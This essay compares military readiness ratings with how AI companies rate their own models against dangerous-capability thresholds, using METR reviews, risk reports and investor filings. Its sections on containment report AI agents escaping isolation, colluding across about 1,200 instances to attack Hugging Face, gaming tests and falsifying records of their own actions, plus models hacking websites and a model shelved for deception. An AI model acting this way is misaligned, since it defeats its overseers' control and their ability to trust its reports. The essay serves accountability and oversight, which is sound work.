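This is a good reason to withhold some of the material, but a company that wanted to appear slower would have withheld the same evidence. Readers have only benchmark estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 and METR's assurance that it saw more. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain.

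### A threshold met in advance

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required a filing that described its risks to investors. Zinner traces one paragraph through three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also deleted a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

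One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document it published about the model's tests and safety) that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two findings are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects.

The November announcement is hard to reconcile with a simple charge of optimism. Anthropic could have waited for finished models to confirm the trend, which by its own account would have meant waiting for late evidence, but it chose the earlier date. It was less open about its reasons. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, and the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic also redacted material from METR's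 assessment, including the forecasts that might explain the decision.

The company's published estimates had also been rising for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and about 1.7 times in its card for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Neither of these outsiders had an obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, so some of the company's error in August may have come from the ordinary difficulty of recognizing a change as it happens. That doesn't explain why Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording.

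### Ruling out a danger when the tests run out

A test can rule out a capability only if the model fails it. Once a model passes most of the available tests, a company has to use other evidence, usually staff surveys, expert judgment or comparisons with earlier models.

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its capability threshold for AI research. It did so because the model had passed most of its automated tests of AI research, according to the system card. None of the 16 believed that better supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with about one in six employees believing it could. Employees also know what their answers imply for the company, which may influence what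 they say.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a small error in its own favor. Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which METR later found was happening.

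METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections, no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence but still criticized the survey. The rating was probably right but poorly supported, and readers can't tell when a poorly supported rating becomes wrong.

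Asking staff how much faster they work with AI raises a different problem. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card gave a median self-reported speedup of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users. A participant in the thread did not believe the numbers, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, these overestimates make a company look closer to its threshold than it is, which is the opposite of an optimistic rating.

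A personal speedup also does not carry over directly to the pace of progress. Cotra works through the difference, starting from METR's finding. Unless training compute also grows faster, doubling overall progress requires researchers to improve their methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speedup came from AI, she uses 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of better methods grows with the square root of labor, so the required speedup in labor is the square:

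2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the required speedup to perhaps 10 times. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they are at least consistent with a doubling of progress. Under the same model of research progress, staff who work twice as fast would improve methods only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress would rise by less than that. The older survey result was therefore compatible with Anthropic's rule-out, even if every respondent was accurate.

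Comparing a new model with earlier ones has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a change in the pace of progress. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's effect on research was "in line with current trends". But the threshold concerns how steep the trend is. Each model can be in line with the one before while capabilities improve twice as fast as they used to, and METR reported such a change two months after the system card.

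In the summary of the September card, Anthropic also cited "external testing" by METR as consistent with its own assessment. But METR (2026) reported that it had relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It added a small number of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, and METR signed off on the final wording. The system card includes this account in full, but someone who read only the summary would have thought the outside check was more independent than it was. METR (2026) worked under the same terms on Mythos 5.2, and judged that model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

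Even a purpose-built test may not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the August report, Anthropic scored its models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares the scores, which were 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. On the combined benchmark score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. An assessor could call Model 2 a large step or a small one, depending on the measure. Neither score directly measures how close the model is to replacing the whole research staff, which is the other way to cross the threshold.

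### Safeguards with unnoticed gaps

The clearest case of a rating that proved too favorable concerns Anthropic's safeguards. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In August it disclosed a gap in these classifiers that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of weapons, though to no higher than "low".

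Mowshowitz describes a similar failure of containment. Models had unintended internet access during an Anthropic evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after incidents at OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore doubts Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models misbehaved.

Safeguard ratings can drift toward optimism even if nobody is dishonest, because a broken classifier looks exactly like a working one until somebody tests it or a dangerous request gets through. A commander whose truck won't start usually finds out the next time someone needs it. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap and changed the old rating. Mowshowitz, who had at first been skeptical of the risk reports, was impressed by how many alarming facts the company volunteered.

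### Findings that went against the company

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer clearly rule out the relevant weapons capability, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, though the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI gave a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a precautionary High rating in cybersecurity.

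In these decisions, the companies resolved doubt against themselves. A commander doing the same would rate a task "untrained" because nobody had shown that the unit could perform it. The burden was moderate, however, since both companies could still release their models. Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it had to comply. A precautionary rating may even be good publicity, because customers can take it as a sign that the model is powerful.

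Anthropic has not always resolved doubt this way. In its September 2026 system card, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. On that basis, it released the general-access version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model, whereas in 2025 it had strengthened protections because it could not rule out a capability. In its August report, Anthropic was more cautious about the risk from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Its argument pointed to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because of its increased uncertainty.

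In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

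OpenAI's decision not to release a finished product is evidence that it does not always rate itself favorably. But the company was under unusual scrutiny at the time. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another incident would have been very damaging. The decision also concerned the model's behavior, so it is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI judges capabilities. And the company lost little time, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

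### The same pressures as a commander?

Commanders sign their units' ratings and believe that their superiors will judge them by those ratings. A co-founder of Anthropic is in charge of its scaling policy, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. So in both settings, the people who make the finding have a stake in it. But a low C-rating may hurt an officer's career whenever it appears, while an unwelcome AI finding hurts most just before a release.

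The consequences of a bad finding also vary more for companies than for commanders. Since February 2026, crossing the AI research threshold has required Anthropic to do little beyond the plans it had already announced, and nine months later it reported the crossing. OpenAI gave up a release because of its finding on GPT-6.1 Astra. These two cases do not fit a rule that companies report bad news only when the consequences are minor. The investor filing adds a pressure that commanders do not face, since shareholders can sue a company that conceals an important risk.

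The rules leave room for judgment in both systems. A commander decides whether a task is "untrained" or "needs practice". Anthropic has more freedom than a commander has in a personnel rating, because it must estimate what progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, and then decide whether further acceleration is "likely". In the worked example, raising AI's share of the speedup from 80% to 100% lowered the bar from 2.67 to 2, and METR called its own estimate of that share substantially uncertain.

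AI companies' reports most resemble military readiness reports in how they drop caveats. GAO found in 1998 that the quarterly reports to Congress described readiness problems only vaguely. Similarly, the public version of the August report omitted the private sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2, and the summary of the September card omitted METR's dependence on company data. Anthropic kept other caveats, such as "with some uncertainty" in that same summary, whereas a C-rating would have given only a number.

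### How much a few cases can prove

The August report shows that a company's public account can be more reassuring than its private one, even when every sentence in the public account is true. The shelved model and the precautionary ratings show that companies sometimes decide against their own interests, but none of this evidence measures the average error in their self-ratings.

Anthropic's description of the acceleration, the gap in its classifiers and the unintended internet access all looked better at first than they turned out to be. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all three would be favorable one time in eight, so they are weak evidence of bias even before considering how the cases came to light. All three come from one company, and reviewers and critics look for understated danger. Few would spend eleven weeks trying to show that a company had been too cautious.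 Precautionary ratings can't be counted as errors in the other direction, because nobody has established whether those models were really below their thresholds.

As with military units, measuring the bias would require a random sample of findings, including undisputed ones, each judged on the evidence the company had at the time. The findings available now are far from a random sample. Outsiders know about the 1.97 figure because Anthropic let METR read the private report, and about the classifier gap because Anthropic disclosed it, so a company that shared nothing would appear to have a better record.

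## Which differences between an army and an AI company matter?

A military reform will help an AI company only if the company's ratings go wrong for the same reasons as a military unit's. Armies and AI companies differ in who can overrule a rating, the consequences of a bad rating, how soon mistakes come to light, and how many ratings there are to learn from. Some of these differences make the two military faults more likely in a company, and others make them easier to catch.

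### Who can overrule the rating

A commander applies a standard that someone else wrote and reports to a superior who can order a recount. At Anthropic, one official helps both to shape the standard and to apply it. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model.

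Other people can check Anthropic's decisions. The board must approve changes to its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report. Staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance could see it, but Anthropic narrowed access because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

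The contrast between the military and an AI company is only partial. Superiors can correct a rating, but much of the pressure that officers described came from them. The Defense Department as a whole also writes its own definitions, much as a company does, but it answers to Congress, which can demand testimony and send auditors. Changing a definition also takes agreement among services with different interests. In 1985 the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Joint Staff blocked proposals that the Army and the Air Force had accepted. Anthropic can change a definition with only a proposal from two executives and the board's approval.

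A company can therefore change its definitions faster than the Pentagon can, whether to fix a bad one or loosen a good one. This makes it more likely that definitions will drift and that optimistic ratings will go uncorrected.

### What bad news costs

Someone in the military usually has a reason to report bad news, because a low readiness rating can bring a unit more resources, but a finding of high capability mainly brings an AI company delay and expense. For example, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements while it assessed Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Good publicity may offset some of this, but a company can get publicity from benchmark scores without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold.

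A company that waits also loses ground to rivals that keep working. In the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's rule began as a narrow exception. Williams and Freund recount that the first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second policy widened the exception to cover any developer that had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead promises less by default, and an appendix lists the situations in which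 it will do more. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence the company needs | What the company will or may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
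| Anthropic's competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard than Anthropic | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
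| A competitor of OpenAI is careless | Rigorous confirmation that it has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards for that capability, under three conditions |

OpenAI must judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports the claim that they are more protective.

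Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if Anthropic and one careless rival are both about to build a highly capable model, because Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. Yet the pressure to hurry is probably greatest in this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" outside the situations those promises cover, but it does not have to. If it goes ahead and its case for doing so depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

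OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge any use of its clause. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise, and it only has to do better than a careless rival. Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

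Readiness ratings have nothing like this. A battalion does not rise from C-3 to C-2 because the battalion next to it is in worse condition. The companies reason that society cares about total risk, which a careful developer cannot reduce if it falls behind. This argument is coherent, but it gives each company a reason to see its rivals as careless.

Companies do sometimes delay releases for safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, lists the company's steps as voluntary actions. The pause therefore shows more about what Anthropic's leaders chose to do than about whether its policy would have made them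 do it. On balance, a company has a stronger motive than an army unit to rate itself optimistically, because few people inside the company gain from bad news.

### Learning from a crisis

The US military has learned several times in a crisis that its forces were less ready than it needed. In July 1950, North Korean tanks broke through the first American ground force sent to stop them, and most of that force's anti-tank weapons could not penetrate their armor. In the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Army discovered weak units without a battle because it had to prepare them to fight. All three crises came before the Army-wide readiness reports, so they did not test those reports, but officials did learn from them which units had problems, whatever anyone had believed before.

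A capability threshold has to work before a crisis, so a company cannot wait for a disaster to reveal that its finding was wrong. The absence of a disaster does not show that the finding was right, either. Suppose a company wrongly rules out a dangerous capability in 20 models, and each mistake has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The chance that nothing happens is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Even a company that was wrong every time would have an 82% chance of a clean record, so a clean record is weak evidence of good judgment. Deliberate tests can provide better evidence, although a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Without such evidence, an overly optimistic finding can go uncorrected for longer in a company than an inflated rating can in an army that regularly sends its units on operations.

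### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an accident tested some of OpenAI's assurances. The company was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target.

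Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Those that joined the attack seemed to do so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

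OpenAI's isolation controls had failed, and its monitoring could not make up for this. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The thresholds did not prevent this either, because only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development. OpenAI later named Astra as its first Critical model and wrote that Astra had no part in the attack, so it had not rated any of the models involved as Critical. The attack shows that models below the Critical threshold can cause serious trouble before release. It does not prove that the ratings were wrong, because the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone.

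By August 7, OpenAI had responded by adding new monitoring whenever Astra used tools, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A visible failure can evidently lead a company to correct its safeguards within weeks, much as the 2017 collisions led the Navy to cancel its mitigation plans.

The investigation also showed how much outsiders depend on a company's consent. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its planned fixes. It could also redact non-public information. The researchers had planned two days at the company but spent six there because OpenAI invited them back twice, in part to fill gaps they had pointed out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that they made some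 drafting and editing choices partly because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26, but Forlini (2026) noted that the company had still not disclosed everything, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Unlike a general, METR has to ask for investigators' access rather than order it. It wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

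The intrusion is stronger evidence about containment than about how OpenAI's released products behave, for which it is weak evidence because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The falsified records are a reason to take that possibility seriously, since a company can learn from an incident only if somebody notices it.

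### A few companies and fast-changing models

About 10,000 US military units have reported their readiness on a common scale, while only a dozen AI companies had safety frameworks at the end of 2025. The small number of companies makes it harder to measure how often their findings are wrong. If inspectors checked 400 randomly chosen unit ratings and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.7% of all ratings were wrong. If they checked eight company findings and found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 31%.

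AI companies produce few findings, which makes it harder to measure how optimistic their ratings are on average but easier for outsiders to investigate each finding closely. METR spent eleven weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic, and nobody could spend that long on each of thousands of battalions.

Frequent revision makes drift more likely. The Army issued 14 versions of its readiness regulation, about two and a half years apart. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026, or about once every five weeks. All four revisions came between its first and second risk reports, so a reader comparing the reports also has to compare two sets of rules.

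OpenAI revised its framework too slowly. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it didn't announce the rewrite until eleven days after it had failed to rule out that level for Astra, and it rated Astra under the old wording. A company whose models change this fast must either revise its rules often or apply rules that no longer fit.

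### When is a revision learning?

The speed of change also supports the best objection to this comparison, that revising a threshold for a new technology is simply learning. The Army could count soldiers and trucks in 1963 and still can. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, nobody had seen the models it was meant to govern. Keeping a badly chosen threshold would make results easy to compare over time, but the company would be measuring the wrong thing.

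Anthropic presented version 3.0 as the result of what it had learned over more than two years. Williams and Freund criticized parts of it but welcomed the company's willingness to revise, and they warned the industry against settling on one approach too early. Frequent revision is not evidence of bad faith, so the objection is correct on that point.

A company may revise a threshold because it has learned something or because it wants to keep its models from crossing it, and in either case it can publish new wording and plausible reasons. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the company publishes its results under both the old and new rules. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the revision has spared the company a duty, and the company should explain why the old threshold was mistaken.

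This matters for Anthropic's July revision, which took effect one week before the cutoff date of the August risk report and could only raise the threshold for the speed of research. It would therefore be useful to know whether Anthropic had met the April condition by the cutoff date. If it had, readers would know that the change in wording decided the result and could judge Anthropic's reasons for it accordingly.

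Publishing both results does not show which wording better tracks the danger. That takes outside evidence, as it does with military definitions. The old tests may also no longer be informative because new models pass them all, in which case the company can report that it could not reach a finding under the old rule. Reporting both results adds little work because the company can usually judge the same evidence under both rules, and it needs to do so only in the first report after a revision.

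## Do objective metrics make ratings more accurate?

A commander who has to count qualified mechanics has less room for optimism than one who has to judge whether a unit is well trained. The military therefore tried several times to replace judgment with numbers, and some AI companies have included numbers in their thresholds. A metric is objective if two people who apply the same rule to the same evidence get the same result, but both may still be wrong about whether the unit can fight or the model is dangerous.

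### Counting training

Training is the hardest resource area to quantify. The Army revised its early, test-based training rating in 1967 and 1969 to make it more objective, but an Army War College team in 1976 called the result "a complex maze". In 1971 the Army replaced that rating with a commander's estimate, which was simpler but easier to get wrong.

Sometimes the estimate was badly wrong. When the Army mobilized three National Guard combat brigades for Operation Desert Shield, their commanders were reporting C-2 and C-3, which meant the brigades needed at most 40 more days of training. According to GAO, active Army officials assessed the brigades themselves and planned for more than three times as many days as the reports indicated. Three part-time brigades are not representative of the whole Army, but an error that large could disrupt a war plan.

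Going back to tests would not have been enough. GAO's *Army Training* (1991) found that evaluations at units' home bases were unrealistic and left out some mission-essential tasks, so a unit could honestly pass a test that was too easy. Robinson, in *Objective Measurement of Training Readiness*, proposed having computers turn soldiers' training records into a rating that would at first supplement and eventually replace the commander's estimate. But a record of completed training does not show how well a unit fights. Mayfield (1992), in *Measurement of Combat Effectiveness During Peacetime Preparation for War*, complained that unit status reports mainly showed how well the Army's support systems had supplied a unit, and that no system predicted its effectiveness in combat.

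The Army tried again in the late 2010s with a standard called Objective T. Commanders still rate each task, but the standard lists what they should consider, such as whether the unit performed the task at night, how many of its leaders and soldiers took part, and what share of the steps it got right. The top rating also requires an evaluator from outside the unit. This leaves less room for the generous choice between "untrained" and "needs practice" described earlier. Finding out whether it also made the ratings more accurate would require comparing units' ratings with their results in demanding exercises, before and after the change.

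### What a band hides

The rules convert even an undisputed count into one of only four grades. In a unit with 100 critical posts, filling the 85th raises the critical-skills measure from P-2 to P-1, but filling the next 15 does not change the grade. For total strength, 90% and 100% are both graded P-1. At the bottom of the scale, a unit with 64% of its critical posts filled gets the same P-4 as a unit with 10%.

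These bands can reward the wrong decision. Suppose two units each have 80 of their 100 critical posts filled, so both rate P-2 on this measure. If the Army moves five specialists from one unit to the other, the unit that gains them rises to P-1 with 85 posts filled, and the other stays at P-2 with 75. The Army can report an additional top-rated unit, although it has no more specialists than before and one unit is weaker.

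Reporting the percentage along with the grade would expose this. But in 2003 GAO found that the personnel bands were still at least ten percentage points wide, and that the rules did not require anyone to report the exact figures outside the Defense Department. The office in charge acknowledged the imprecision and hoped that a planned new system, DRRS, would help.

Secrecy is part of the difficulty, since an enemy would want to know which units are short of people. When GAO compared readiness across the forces in 2021, it published only the direction of each change and kept the detailed ratings in classified versions of the report.

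### From 650 indicators to 11

Another way to improve a rating is to measure more. In 1994 GAO visited 39 military commands and defense agencies and listed more than 650 indicators that commands were already tracking for their own use. It asked the commands to rate each indicator's importance, value for predicting changes in readiness, and data quality. GAO recommended that the department consider 26 of them, including personnel turnover, maintenance backlogs, morale, and the number of people who could not deploy. These 26 indicators were meant to give early warning, because a C-rating describes a unit only on the day of the report.

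A study funded by the department judged 19 of the 26 useful, and Congress later made a very similar list of 19 mandatory. By 2003 the department was reporting 11 of the required 19, according to GAO. It had reasons for omitting the other eight, some of them sensible. For example, it had no source of data on morale, and it considered training funds a poor measure of readiness.

The indicators Congress did receive were hard to use. The department reported the size of the maintenance backlog without explaining whether the backlog had made any unit less ready. It also reported how much time units spent deployed or training away from home. Its own plan had noted that either too much or too little could signal a problem, but it never defined too much or too little. Officials replied that more detailed analysis might take so long that the report would be out of date.

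### An 80% goal for fighter aircraft

In September 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis told the Air Force and the Navy to raise the mission-capable rates of several fighter types to at least 80% within about a year. The Navy announced in 2019 that its F/A-18 Super Hornets had reached the goal. The Air Force's F-22s and F-35s fell well short, and the Defense Department did not renew the goal for the following year.

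The F-35's mission capable rate in fiscal 2021 was 66.8%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. An aircraft counts as mission capable if it can carry out at least one of its missions, so a jet that can fly patrols but not attack ground targets may still count. The same article reports a more recent GAO finding that only one in four F-35s could perform all of its missions. A military task force recommended this stricter measure in 1994. The Defense Department argued that both measures were useful, because a partly working aircraft still has some value, and GAO agreed.

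A squadron can also raise its rate without receiving any new parts. Suppose four of its ten jets are each missing a different part, so 60% are mission capable. If mechanics use parts from one of the four to repair the other three, the rate rises to 90%. The squadron can fly three more jets, but it has used up one aircraft and a lot of labor. Congress required the department to report how often units take parts from one piece of equipment to repair another, which helps readers interpret the mission capable rate.

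There is also evidence that the services reported these rates fairly honestly. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* covered 46 types of aircraft, and only three met their mission-capable goals in most years from fiscal 2011 to 2019, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If the services had inflated the rates to meet the goals, far more types should have met them. Pressure to report good results seems to distort counts of working aircraft less than estimates of how well a unit is trained.

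### More resources, lower mission ratings

DRRS records both resource ratings (C-ratings) and commanders' judgments of whether their units can do their missions, so GAO could compare the two. It examined selected forces from fiscal 2017 through 2019.

| What happened to the two ratings | Forces |
|---|---|
| Both rose | Ground |
| Both fell | Sea |
| Resource ratings rose while mission ratings fell | Air, space and cyber |

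GAO divided these forces into 19 groups, such as fighters and destroyers. Resource ratings rose in ten groups, but mission ratings rose in only five.

The table does not show which rating was right. Units may have received people and equipment that they could not yet use well. Commanders may also have judged their units against harder missions, because the 2018 National Defense Strategy shifted attention toward war with major powers. Officials said that the services had no numerical goals for mission ratings, but that three of the four had goals for resource ratings, ranging from 66% to 80% of units at C-1 or C-2. People tend to work on the number that has a target, which would explain part of the gap, though GAO did not test this and its sample does not represent the whole military.

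Someone who saw only the resource ratings would have thought that air, space and cyber forces were improving. The mission ratings, though more subjective, indicated a problem that the resource ratings did not.

### Numbers in AI frameworks

The first AI frameworks included several numbers that later versions dropped, such as Anthropic's 50% success rate on autonomy tasks, its sixfold compute margin, and Google DeepMind's tripling of algorithmic progress. The companies had chosen these numbers before anyone knew how scores related to harm. The Army's 85% line for critical skills was also somewhat arbitrary, but the Army had long experience of what happens to a unit that lacks mechanics.

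Version 2 of OpenAI's framework still has a number in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can cross the threshold by producing a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. The fraction is exact, but the framework does not define how to compare the size of two improvements, so people applying the same rule could disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

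xAI relied more directly on benchmarks. Its framework of August 2025 allowed the company to release a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a rule like this much more easily than they can check Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. But the rule has the same defect as the military bands, because a model that is dishonest 49% of the time passes just as one at 5% does.

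A model can also meet the limit on restricted requests without being safe. Suppose it answers 4% of them, and an attacker rewords the same request 20 times. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The score measures how the model responds to an average request, but the danger comes from a persistent person who needs only one answer.

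### Tying a halt to the time horizon

Some critics want a stricter trigger that the company does not calculate itself. One proposal is that AI developers should halt when METR measures a model's 50% time horizon at more than two months. The reasoning is that a good researcher needs about two months to write a paper for a leading AI conference.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that the model completes a task is

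p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. The AI itself usually finishes much faster.

A time horizon is also only an average. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

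The proposal has advantages. An outside group already produces the number, and a company could not change it by rewording its policy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures make it possible to estimate when the halt would come.

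| Meaning of "two months" | Hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Time until the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | About 350 | 3.7 | 13 months |
| Calendar time | About 1,460 | 5.8 | 21 months |

Working time is the natural reading, because METR counts the hours people spend on a task. But a rule meant to stop a company would have to specify working time, since the difference between the readings amounts to more than seven months.

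Objective metrics are also subject to measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less reliable. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace the halt would come more than four months too early or too late.

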